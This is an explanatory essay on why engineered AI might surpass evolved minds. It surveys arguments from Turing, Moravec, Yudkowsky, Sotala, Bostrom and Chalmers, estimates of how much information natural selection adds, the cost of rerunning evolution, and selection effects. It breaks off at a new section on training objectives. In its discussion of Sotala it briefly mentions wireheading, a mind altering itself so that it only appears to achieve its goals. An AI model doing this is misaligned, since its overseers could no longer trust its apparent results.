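# Advantages of designed intelligences over biological ones: chosen goals, modularity, pruning and training on the human record

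## The argument that designed minds have an advantage over evolved ones

A designed intelligence is a system whose architecture, training objective and training data are chosen by engineers, even if its inner workings are learned in training rather than programmed. Large language models, which power today's chatbots and coding agents, are a familiar example. An evolved intelligence is a mind that gets its innate structure from natural selection and develops further by learning during its lifetime. Humans are the most capable known example.

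Since at least 1950, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that designed minds should have an advantage over evolved ones. Natural selection produced human intelligence slowly and without aiming at it, whereas engineers pursue it deliberately and can do at least four things that selection cannot: choose what they train a system to do, build it out of separable parts, delete what it does not need, and train it on the records of billions of human lives. On this view, designed systems should reach and then surpass human-level general intelligence, meaning the ability to match capable people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how each kind of mind comes about.

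### How evolution makes a mind

Natural selection works on heritable differences. Offspring differ slightly from their parents because of errors in copying DNA (mutations) and, in sexual reproduction, the reshuffling of the parents' genes. Some variants leave more descendants than others in their environment, so their genes become more common. Biologists call an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations its fitness. Natural selection favors traits, including intelligence, only when they raise fitness, and intelligence declines when its drawbacks for reproduction outweigh its benefits.

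A genome is more like a recipe for growing a brain than a blueprint of the finished one. Genes code for proteins, some of those proteins switch other genes on and off, and the cells divide, migrate and send out fibres towards chemical signals. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each worth at most two bits, so it would fit into less than a gigabyte. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives round figures of a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses for the human brain. The genome is too small to list those connections one by one, let alone their strengths.

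The genome fixes the brain's regions, cell types and rough wiring, and which experiences feel good or bad. Experience then adjusts the synapses over years. An adult mind is therefore the product of both evolution, a very long process whose results are stored in DNA, and learning, a much shorter one whose results are stored in synapses. What a person has learned is lost when they die, except for what they said, showed or wrote down.

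### How engineers make one

A neural network starts as a design and a set of random numbers. The design, called the architecture, specifies how many layers of simple computing units the network has, which units feed into which, and what arithmetic they perform. The numbers, called parameters or weights, set how strongly each unit affects the next. Large models have billions or more of these numbers, which encode nothing before training.

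Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict text. The model reads tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The objective is a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next. A model that gave the right token a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.30 at that position. At 20% the loss is about 1.61. Calculus then supplies, for every weight *w*, the slope of the loss *L* with respect to that weight, and gradient descent moves each weight a little way downhill:

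*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineers pick. They repeat the step over an enormous amount of text, and the model has to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning because all of these help with prediction.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a repair to a program, and a scoring rule (or another model trained on human judgements) gives the attempt a reward. Gradient methods again do the adjusting. In the simplest version,

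*w* ← *w* + η · *R* · ∂log *p*/∂*w*

where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the actions it took and *R* is the reward relative to an average attempt. Actions from better-than-average attempts become more likely and actions from worse ones less likely.

A modern neural network is only partly designed. Engineers choose the objective, the data and the architecture, but training sets the individual weights. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing gave an early reason why this might be necessary. He estimated that, at his own pace of about a thousand digits of code a day, some sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for human in conversation. He proposed instead to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it, though he noted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This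 is still roughly true, and superposition, the storage of more features in a network than it has neurons, makes the network harder to understand. That ignorance matters because some of the supposed advantages of design require only a choice of training, while others require someone to understand the result.

### From Turing's child machine to a list of ten advantages

Turing compared his procedure with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be quicker than evolution, since a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, without waiting for a random mutation. He also noted that the information a pupil receives through rewards and punishments cannot exceed the number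 of them given, so the teacher needs another channel, such as language. Present practice is similar, in that models learn most of what they know from text before training with rewards begins.

Turing offered no evidence that we can expect to build intelligence. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, looked for such evidence among animals. If intelligence had appeared only once, it might be a fluke, but Moravec, a roboticist, counted several independent appearances. Octopuses and squid are molluscs. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was, on his account, something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves, yet they have large brains and imaging eyes of their own. He describes a filmed octopus that found a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It moved between the bowl and its lair for a long while, then gripped the bowl, wrapped a tentacle round the cork and pulled.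 Birds split from the human line some 300 million years ago and handle difficult learning tasks with forebrain regions that mammals do not have. Moravec thought that several successes under such constraints should give people great confidence that they could do the same "in short order". He compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and engineers surpassed them within decades once they had enough power for the weight.

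The animal evidence is good, but it only supports intelligence below the human level. Moravec conceded that no other species has developed a culture comparable to ours. Evolution seems to produce problem solving at the level of an octopus repeatedly, but intelligence capable of algebra has appeared only once.

Moravec thought computing power was what machines lacked, and he tried to measure the gap. He estimated that the human visual system performs about ten thousand simple operations a second, each covering a million-pixel image. A PDP-10, a standard research computer of the time, would have needed 160 seconds for one such operation, making it too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He thought electronics could close that gap in about a decade.

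*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), under the initials JMC (presumably the AI pioneer John McCarthy), argues against Moravec that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It also rejects the inference that machines should use neural networks because animals do, since evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. Moravec's position has held up better than these objections, since the leading designed minds are neural networks that use vast amounts of computation. But they also needed new architectures and training methods, so it remains true that processing power alone does not guarantee human-level intelligence.

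Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter shifted the argument from power to method. He pointed out that natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot assemble a complex function unless the prerequisites are already useful for other reasons. A human designer can change several components at once and prepare today for an upgrade planned for next year. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that human ancestors and AI would reach general intelligence by different routes. Human ancestors had very complex brains before they had general intelligence, whereas a successful AI project would more likely begin with a complete, general but feeble system and add complexity later.

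He also listed the advantages of humans, which later writers did less often. He wrote that humans definitely had flexible general intelligence and a huge base of evolved complexity, and probably had more raw computing power and more accumulated refinement at the lower levels. The definite advantages of computer programs were that they did not get bored or make slips of short-term memory, ran long chains of simple steps very fast, and could be reconfigured at will by intelligent people. The likely advantages he listed for minds in general included a sensory modality for program code and freedom from traits that once served evolutionary fitness but now get in people's way, such as boredom when doing taxes.

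He then warned that the strengths of computer programs "will not necessarily carry over to real AI", because a real AI is no more a computer program than a human is a cell. Language models have since supported this 2002 warning. They have made mistakes in long multiplication while running on chips that multiply almost flawlessly.

### Two lists, and the four advantages that matter here

The fullest lists came a decade later. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what might help a mind running on a computer achieve its goals better than people do. He included uploads, which are hypothetical human minds copied into software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

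| Kind of advantage | Sotala (2012) | Bostrom (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Serial speed; parallel power and memory | Speed of components; speed of internal communication; number of components; storage; reliability, lifespan and sensors |
| Changing the mind itself | Better algorithms; new mental modules; modifiable motivation | Editability; new modules, modalities and algorithms |
| Having many copies | Copyability; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills | Duplicability; goal coordination; memory sharing |
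| Avoiding human failings | Biases from limited computation or false assumptions; human-centred biases; socially motivated beliefs | No separate entry |

The case for design has to rest on what engineers can choose about the mind itself, because the advantages with the most impressive numbers come from computer hardware. Bostrom compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 signals a second with a processor's two billion cycles a second, and nerve fibres that conduct at 120 metres a second or less with optical links that work at the speed of light. An uploaded human brain would have these advantages too, and would be as easy to copy as any other file, though nobody had designed its mind.

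Choosing a system's goals is close to what Sotala calls modifiable motivation. The builders of an artificial mind can leave out boredom and fatigue from the start. Sotala also warns of wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not.

Both lists include modularity, in the form of new mental modules. Bostrom gives the example of vision, which takes massive computation but feels effortless because people have dedicated neural machinery for it. They have none for engineering or business strategy, so they must rely on slow general-purpose thinking. A mind with purpose-built machinery for those fields would have a great advantage.

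Neither list has a separate entry for pruning, the removal of parts from a trained network. The closest items are Bostrom's editability and Sotala's suggestion that an artificial mind might never have human biases.

Neither Sotala nor Bostrom lists training on the human record, the advantage of starting from everything people have written. Sotala's transfer of skills and Bostrom's memory sharing are about machines passing on what they have learned to other machines. Both men wrote before text prediction became the main way to build general-purpose systems, and this freedom, which may be the most important of the four, seems to have been hard to see in advance.

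Sotala wrote that many of the advantages on his list depend on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and that they shrink to the extent that this is false. He was thinking of artificial minds that people might deliberately build to be legible, perhaps able to read their own design documents. The networks that engineers train are not designed that way. Engineers can choose a network's training text or reward without understanding the network, so Sotala's condition matters much less for those choices than for swapping or deleting parts of it.

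### The argument as premises

None of these authors states the argument in a form that covers all four freedoms. The reconstruction below borrows from each of them, and its wording belongs to none:

1. Natural selection built general intelligence under tight constraints and without aiming at it.
2. Engineers are free of those constraints in four ways: they can choose the objective, build from separable parts, remove what a system does not need, and train it on the human record.
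3. These freedoms yield more capable minds.
4. Nothing that evolution supplied and design lacks is indispensable.

Therefore designed minds can match human minds and pass them.

The statement about natural selection is the least controversial of the four, and a much shorter argument starts from almost the same place. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence, that if evolution could do so then people can too before long, and hence that they will, unless disaster, disinclination or active prevention stops them. He notes that one could avoid this conclusion by holding that evolution had superintelligent help, relied on non-mechanical processes, needed a history too complex to duplicate, or was enormously lucky. Luck is the serious worry, and Carl Shulman and Bostrom later tried to estimate how much was involved. They replaced the fact that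 evolution produced intelligence with the claim that this was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes, as quoted in *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*.

Engineers largely do have the four freedoms, but it does not follow that these freedoms produce better minds. The freedom to delete any weight in a network has little value to someone who does not know what the weight does. Someone free to choose any objective must still express it as something a computer can score. Each freedom needs its own evidence, because the claim could easily turn out to be true of training on the human record but doubtful for modular construction.

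The assumption that a designed mind will lack no indispensable ingredient is the easiest to overlook, because lists of advantages cover what design adds and not what it leaves out. Yudkowsky favours the argument's conclusion but provides some of the best material against this assumption. The first AI researchers thought the senses were irrelevant to general intelligence and built systems without them, and the approach failed. Yudkowsky also cites evidence from brain injuries that the brain's machinery for recognising faces, which an engineer might drop as unnecessary, helps people acquire fine visual expertise of any kind. He recommends that anyone simplifying the human design should do it "with a healthy dose of anxiety that we will leave out something important". Present systems might be missing, among other things, the human ability to learn from very little data and to go on learning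 for decades.

The word "lacks" could mean that today's methods do not include some ingredient, or that no engineered system could ever have it. Chalmers has a separate argument that addresses only the second meaning. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Copying the whole brain would copy the indispensable ingredients without anyone having to know which they are. An ingredient missing from current designs is therefore a reason to expect delay. It would be a permanent obstacle only if thought had something like a non-physical component, for which Chalmers sees little evidence.

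### How strong a conclusion

People who accept the argument often accept different versions of it. The weakest is that designed systems can be superior at particular tasks. This version requires no assumption about indispensable ingredients, only that some freedom in design helps with the task, and examples are old and plentiful. Sotala mentions a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, using a program nobody considered a mind. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

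A stronger version holds that designed systems can in principle reach human-level generality. Moravec's animal examples and Chalmers's premises support this version, and the case for it seems strong. It sets no date, or only a very loose one, since Chalmers uses "before long" to mean "within centuries". Bostrom's claim is also of this type. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, reports that nobody knows how intelligent a biological or synthetic mind could be, but that we can be confident synthetic minds can go much further.

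The comparison with evolution gives very little support to the separate claim that machines will soon reach human-level generality. That claim requires that the methods engineers now have, or are about to find, lack nothing essential. Chalmers collected earlier predictions, among them a machine surpassing all human intellect by 2000 (the statistician I. J. Good, writing in 1965) and a runaway growth of machine intelligence by 2021 (Yudkowsky, writing in 1996). Both dates have passed. Chalmers gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, because software was the bottleneck and no one had come close to the right algorithms. He was writing before today's language models existed. The failed predictions do not show that human-level AI is impossible in principle. Evidence that it will arrive soon has to come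 from what present systems can do and where they still fall short.

In a 2013 commentary on Sotala for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher distinguishes an advantage over human minds from a decisive advantage. A machine has an advantage if it does better than people in some respect. Danaher is concerned with the intelligence explosion, Good's idea that machines better than people at designing machines would build still better ones, which would do the same in turn. He argues that this requires machines to be better than people in all the key cognitive dimensions needed to design intelligent machines.

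Sotala's own discussion of parallel computing shows how much difference this can make. He cites Amdahl's law, by which *n* processors speed up a program by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

where *f* is the fraction of the work that they can share out. If they can share out 90% of it, a thousand processors make the program less than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as ever. A mind with a thousandfold advantage at nine parts of a job and none at the tenth would be in much the same position, at least if it had to do every part. Sotala notes the standard reply, that extra processors let one tackle a bigger problem in the same time, and for some kinds of research this may be what counts.

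Danaher thought Sotala's advantages together made "a reasonably powerful case" for decisive superiority, though not a complete one. He doubted, for instance, that copies of a machine would co-operate as perfectly as Sotala supposed, since some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent system. He argued that computers are already faster and more efficient than people in certain respects, so they would have a decisive advantage if they could also acquire all the competencies that general intelligence needs. Listing the advantages of machines does not show that they can acquire those competencies.

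## What natural selection cannot do and an engineer can

The case that designed intelligences can improve on biological ones starts from the claim that natural selection built general intelligence under tight constraints and without aiming at it. But selection also produced eyes, immune systems and brains, which scientists only partly understand and doctors often fail to repair, so it might have left little room for improvement.

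In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn this doubt into a test, the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if a change would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? When nobody can answer, they suspect that the change has a large hidden drawback. They had drugs and genetic changes for people in mind, but anyone who claims that a designed mind will beat a brain in some respect should also be able to explain why brains have not already evolved that advantage.

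Bostrom and Sandberg's "The Wisdom of Nature" gives three possible reasons why evolution has not already made a proposed improvement to humans. Circumstances may have changed since the trait evolved (changed tradeoffs), people may want something other than fitness (value discordance), or selection may have been unable to produce the improvement (evolutionary restrictions).

### Changed tradeoffs and the price of energy

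Blood that clots quickly saved lives when people were often wounded, and this benefit outweighed a higher risk of embolism. Wounds are now rarer, so some people do better with slower clotting. Low-dose aspirin provides this, though it can irritate the stomach.

Energy is the tradeoff that matters most for intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg put the brain at 2% of body mass and about 20% of energy use, or roughly 20 watts in an adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day. In newborns it uses 60% of the body's energy, which leaves less for the rest of the body to grow. A brain that used more energy meant more time searching for food, and a larger one had to fit through the birth canal. Bats that hunt in uncluttered surroundings, where flying takes a lot of energy and hunting takes little thought, have relatively small brains.

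Engineers face a much looser limit on power. The largest AI data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, and a full gigawatt would run fifty million brains. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years, which a gigawatt site uses in 19 seconds. A site's power cannot all be attributed to one mind, since the site may be training a model that will later run in many copies, or serving many users at once. But if a gigawatt site held a million conversations at once, each would have a kilowatt, enough for fifty brains.

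So designed systems pass the challenge here, but partly by using more power. No forager could have fed a brain that needed a kilowatt. Being able to use more power is an advantage for anyone who can pay for the electricity, but it isn't evidence that engineers make better use of each watt than natural selection did.

### Value discordance

People can improve on an evolved design by their own standards without being better engineers than evolution, because their goals are different. Contraception is the clearest biological example. Natural selection would never produce an easy way to turn off fertility, because organisms that had it would leave fewer descendants, but many people want one.

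Bostrom and Sandberg argue that anyone who gives this answer should not only say that people value the trait, but also name the effect that would have reduced fitness and judge it acceptable. They imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Among hunter-gatherers, its users might have spared enemies who later returned, and made less convincing threats of revenge. Those drawbacks explain why selection did not make people more compassionate, and many people would now accept them. If nobody can think of a drawback, the drug probably has an effect that nobody has understood.

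Natural selection could favour mathematical ability only so far as it helped people survive and raise children, and hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten. Engineers can reward a model only for correct proofs, and the model does not also have to find food, attract a mate or notice predators. The engineers do need a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what they want, and they are lucky that correct proofs are a good one for mathematical ability.

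Taking advantage of changed tradeoffs or value discordance doesn't require much talent. In one of Bostrom and Sandberg's comparisons, a mediocre technician who could never design a car might still turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. That is reassuring for human enhancement, which starts from a working brain, but much less so for AI, which starts from random numbers. Changed tradeoffs and value discordance explain why a mind better suited to present purposes could exist, but they don't show that anyone can build it.

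### Restrictions: materials, intermediate steps and time

Evolutionary restrictions are more relevant to the claim about design, because they prevented selection from making changes that would have increased fitness.

Some restrictions on natural selection are physical. Cells build with proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy that a cell gets from one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel, so no animal has diamond teeth. For the same reason, Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have produced high-performance silicon chips to assist neurons. People who argue from computer hardware tend to overlook their caution that selection must have been unable to achieve the effect by any means. Selection could not make a chip, but it made neurons, which also compute. The restriction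 on materials explains why no brain has a two-gigahertz clock, but it explains little about abilities that do not depend on one.

A second restriction is that every intermediate form has to survive, which follows from the lack of foresight that Yudkowsky stressed. This can leave a species at a local optimum, where any small change would make the design worse but some large change would make it better. The human appendix may be an example. Removing it would probably have raised fitness in the past, since appendicitis was often fatal and tended to strike the young. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection would have to pass through the dangerous small sizes to get rid of the organ. A surgeon can avoid those intermediate sizes by removing the whole appendix in one operation.

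Engineers make this kind of jump regularly. After 2017, builders of language models switched from recurrent networks, which read a text one word after another, to transformers, which process the words of a passage in parallel. They didn't need to find a series of working hybrids between the two. A network also doesn't have to be useful during training, so engineers can keep training it for days while it still produces nonsense.

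The contrast between natural selection and engineering is less sharp during training. Gradient descent also takes small steps and cannot look ahead, so it could in principle stop at a local optimum too. The people who choose the architecture and restart runs that go badly can look ahead, but their foresight is also limited. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, warns that researchers follow trends and refine existing models when they should be exploring new ones, which can leave a whole field at a local optimum.

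Sexual reproduction adds another obstacle, which the sickle-cell gene illustrates. One copy protects against malaria, while two cause a potentially fatal anaemia. Suppose that people with no copies lose a fraction *s* of their fitness to malaria and people with two copies lose a fraction *t* to anaemia. Under random mating the gene settles at a frequency of

*s* / (*s* + *t*)

If malaria reduces the reproductive success of people without the sickle-cell gene by 10%, and sickle-cell anaemia is always fatal, natural selection keeps the gene at a frequency of about 9%. About 83% of newborns then have no protection from malaria, 17% have one copy of the gene and are protected, and nearly 1% have two copies and the fatal disease. It would be best for everybody to have one copy, but inheritance can't maintain this, because two parents with one copy each have a one-in-four chance of having a child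 with two. A developer who finds the best version of a model can avoid this problem by copying it exactly.

Selection also spreads existing improvements slowly. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. With a 10% advantage it takes 92 generations. They call the mutation recessive, but their figures fit the formula ln(9,999)/*s*, where *s* is the advantage, which holds for a mutation that helps even in a single copy. A fully recessive mutation helps only people with two copies, who are very rare at first, so at a 0.1% advantage it would need about ten million generations.

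### How much information selection adds per generation

Biologists have tried to calculate how slow natural selection is in general. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post, gives the simplest version of the calculation. If two parents have sixteen children and two survive to breed, selection has picked one in eight. Picking one in eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so in this case selection can add at most three bits of information per generation.

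In a 1999 model by the physicist David MacKay, a population that varies only through mutation gains at most about one bit of information per generation. Sexual reproduction, which recombines the parents' genes, can raise the gain to the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the size of the genome.

The square root comes from the spread among offspring. In a simple model, the genome is a set of *G* switches, each set well or badly, and fitness is the number set well. In a random population this number has a standard deviation of √*G*/2. If the better half of the offspring survive, the average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√*G* switches. For a hundred million switches, that is 4,000 in one generation. Recombination then reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores much of the spread, so the next round of selection can raise the average by nearly as much. Without recombination, selection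 soon uses up the differences, and further gains depend on new mutations.

These assumptions are generous. In the model, the effects of genes add up, whereas real genes interact, and reshuffling them can break a combination that worked. The model also assumes that selection ranks the whole population by a single score in every generation. Selection in the wild is usually weak, and much of it acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites.

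Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a bound that does not need additive fitness. They measure information by how far selection shifts the likely states of a population away from what chance and mutation would have produced. Per generation it can grow by at most

*k* · *N* · *C*

bits, where *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies within the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. When selection is weak, *C* is about the variance in relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2. A sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.01 could thus gain up to about 144 bits per generation.

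This is well above the "few bits" that Bostrom and Sandberg take from an earlier paper by Worden. Hledík and colleagues attribute the difference to the deterministic models used by Worden and, before him, the geneticist Motoo Kimura. In the extreme case, where only carriers of a gene may breed, selection gains one bit for each unit of *C*. Weak selection can gain up to *N* bits per unit, because it shifts the odds slightly over many generations and wastes less selection on controlling the path the population takes. Since many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, weak selection on each gene is probably common.

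The forum post also proposed a limit on how much information selection can maintain against mutation, but its author then wrote a simulation that didn't match the limit. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the maintainable information scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Hledík and colleagues find the same relationship for weak selection when mutations are frequent relative to population size.

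How much information selection could have added during human evolution depends heavily on the choice of bound. About 240,000 generations of 25 years separate people from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 30 kilobytes, about as much as a five-thousand-word article. At 144 bits, the total is about 4 megabytes. At MacKay's 4,000 bits, it would exceed the hundred million switches in the example, so the bound would no longer be a constraint. It is therefore safer to say that selection gets very little information from each life, essentially how many offspring an organism left, than to say that it had too little overall.

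Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than natural selection does. Testing a hundred billion weights one at a time, as mutation does, would take a hundred billion separate runs. A single backward pass computes how the model's error changes with each weight, using about twice the arithmetic of running the model forwards. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights at once.

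A training step adds far fewer than a hundred billion bits, because the training text limits what the model can learn from it. A token the model gave a 10% chance carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of surprise, so a batch of a million such tokens supplies at most 3.3 million bits. This is about 800 times MacKay's 4,000 bits and 23,000 times the 144 bits in the other example. A training step also takes seconds or minutes, while a human generation takes 25 years. So even under the most generous bound, the claim that selection worked under tight constraints holds for speed of learning.

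### The cost of running evolution again

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) tries to estimate how much computation natural selection used, to see whether engineers could produce intelligence by simulating evolution on a computer.

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, leaving out the evolution of cells and metabolism because a computer runs on mains electricity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans before agriculture had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total, less than a ten-millionth of that number.

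Simulating a billion years of activity in these 10²⁵ neurons within one year means running a billion times faster than real time. Each second of computing must therefore cover 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neuron-seconds. The computing power this requires depends on how much detail each neuron needs.

| Model of the neuron | Operations per simulated second | Speed needed for a one-year run (operations per second) | Total operations |
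|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Detailed, with many compartments | About 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of speeds from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end seems too low by a factor of a thousand. At 10³¹, each neuron would get about one operation every 17 minutes of simulated time. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models from 10³⁴ instead of 10³⁷.

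The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and they expected a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take about a century to reach 10³¹ and about 120 years to reach the corrected figure of 10³⁴.

Published estimates for the largest AI training runs are around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The smallest rerun in the table needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ times as many operations, and the largest about 8 × 10²⁴ times as many. Newer runs may be larger than the published estimates, but a factor of ten either way hardly matters when the gap is this large.

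The comparison does not show that engineers are at least a hundred trillion times more efficient than evolution, mainly because the two processes started with different things. Evolution began its billion years with the simplest nervous systems, while a language model begins with text by people whose brains evolution had already produced, and engineers with the same kind of brain choose its architecture. Much of the computationally demanding search was finished before training began, so the 5 × 10²⁶ figure does not include it.

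The evolutionary figure is also an upper bound on the search, because it counts every operation in every nervous system, and most of those operations controlled the movements of insects. Shulman and Bostrom list other inefficiencies that an engineer could avoid. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations, and selects only weakly for learning in dangerous environments, where few animals live long enough to benefit from it. An engineer could instead use a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. But their estimate excludes the bodies and surroundings that an engineer might have to simulate, which evolution did not.

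Comparing training with one human lifetime is fairer in some ways, and it gives the opposite impression. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons running for thirty years performs about 10²³ operations if each neuron is modelled very simply, and about 10²⁶ under the Hodgkin-Huxley model. The largest training runs exceed both figures. Hannun points out that a person becomes intelligent in a few years only because the genome carries the results of nearly four billion years of evolution. A person inherits those results as brain structure, while a language model gets some of them indirectly, through text.

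Hannun concluded in 2021 that AI researchers should invest more in evolutionary methods, though he conceded that these had so far brought limited improvements and that human design usually did better. The leading language models since then have been trained by gradient descent on text. This is some evidence that engineers do better to avoid evolution's method than to speed it up, at least while evolved minds are available to learn from.

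### Whether evolution was lucky

All these comparisons assume that evolution on Earth is a fair sample of what evolution can do, which may be false. Whether human-level intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders how often it arises lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, we cannot tell which is the case from the mere fact that humans evolved.

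Shulman and Bostrom discuss two rules for reasoning about such cases. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers of some kind. If the kind is "evolved intelligent beings", then all of them will find that their ancestors evolved intelligence, however hard it was, so the observation is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Finding a trait that intelligent observers do not need, such as echolocation, does provide such evidence about that trait. Someone who thinks it equally likely that echolocation appears on 1% or on 100% of inhabited planets, and who then finds it on Earth, should consider the 100% figure a hundred times likelier than the 1% figure.

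Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers. Other things being equal, this makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely than hard evolution, which would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology. But the same assumption makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if one gives that idea any nonzero probability at the start. People who find this conclusion absurd will not want to base a forecast about AI on the assumption.

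Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the best reply to the selection effect comes from convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar abilities in separate lineages. Moravec used this evidence too. Shulman and Bostrom find it particularly valuable because the selection effect does not explain it. Observers could exist without clever octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago. Their other cases include Betty, a captive crow who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. They also cite elephants, which split from the human lineage about 100 million years ago, use tools and pass the mirror test.

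Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge three gaps in this reply. Nervous systems, they say, evolved only once, so that step may have been the lucky one. The shared ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible, much as animals with very different eyes all inherited the same light-sensitive proteins. And an octopus's intelligence may work in a way that can't be extended to human abilities, just as a chess program can't be extended to conversation. In slides on the same question, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step to it from animals like the octopus is hard, or the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend.

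The timing of human evolution gives some evidence about the last step. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If evolution needs *n* such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth stays habitable for about 5.5 billion years, of which some 1.1 billion remain. Among planets where all the steps succeed in time, the fraction that finish as early as Earth is therefore (4.4/5.5)ⁿ, which is 21% for seven steps and about 0.1% for thirty. The date at which humans appeared is thus consistent with a few hard steps but not with hundreds.

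The hard steps that succeeded should also be spread fairly evenly over the available time. If there were seven and the last was human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees is about 0.8%. So there was probably at most one hard step between that ancestor and people. But even one would undermine the argument, because it would lie exactly where the animal evidence stops, and no second species has reached human level to show that the step was easy. Shulman and Bostrom note that this absence is only weak evidence of difficulty, since the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans have already caused mass extinctions, including, by their account, those of all other hominids.

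They conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats this conclusion and describes their work as useful mainly for sorting biased evidence from unbiased. The conclusion seems right but modest. The evidence rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but leaves open at least one that would matter a great deal to engineers.

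The worry about luck applies much less to present systems, though, for the same reason that the computing gap is such weak evidence. Even if human intelligence was a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident, that accident has already happened, and humans have written billions of pages. Engineers who train systems on those pages do not need the same kind of luck. They would need it if they tried to evolve a mind from nothing, or if some essential part of human intelligence was never written down.

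## Choosing what a system is trained to do

Natural selection favours only fitness, whereas engineers can directly reward correct proofs, accurate next-word predictions or the right shape for a protein. How much they gain from choosing the objective depends on whether training creates new abilities and whether the trained system does what they intended.

### Four things that people call a goal

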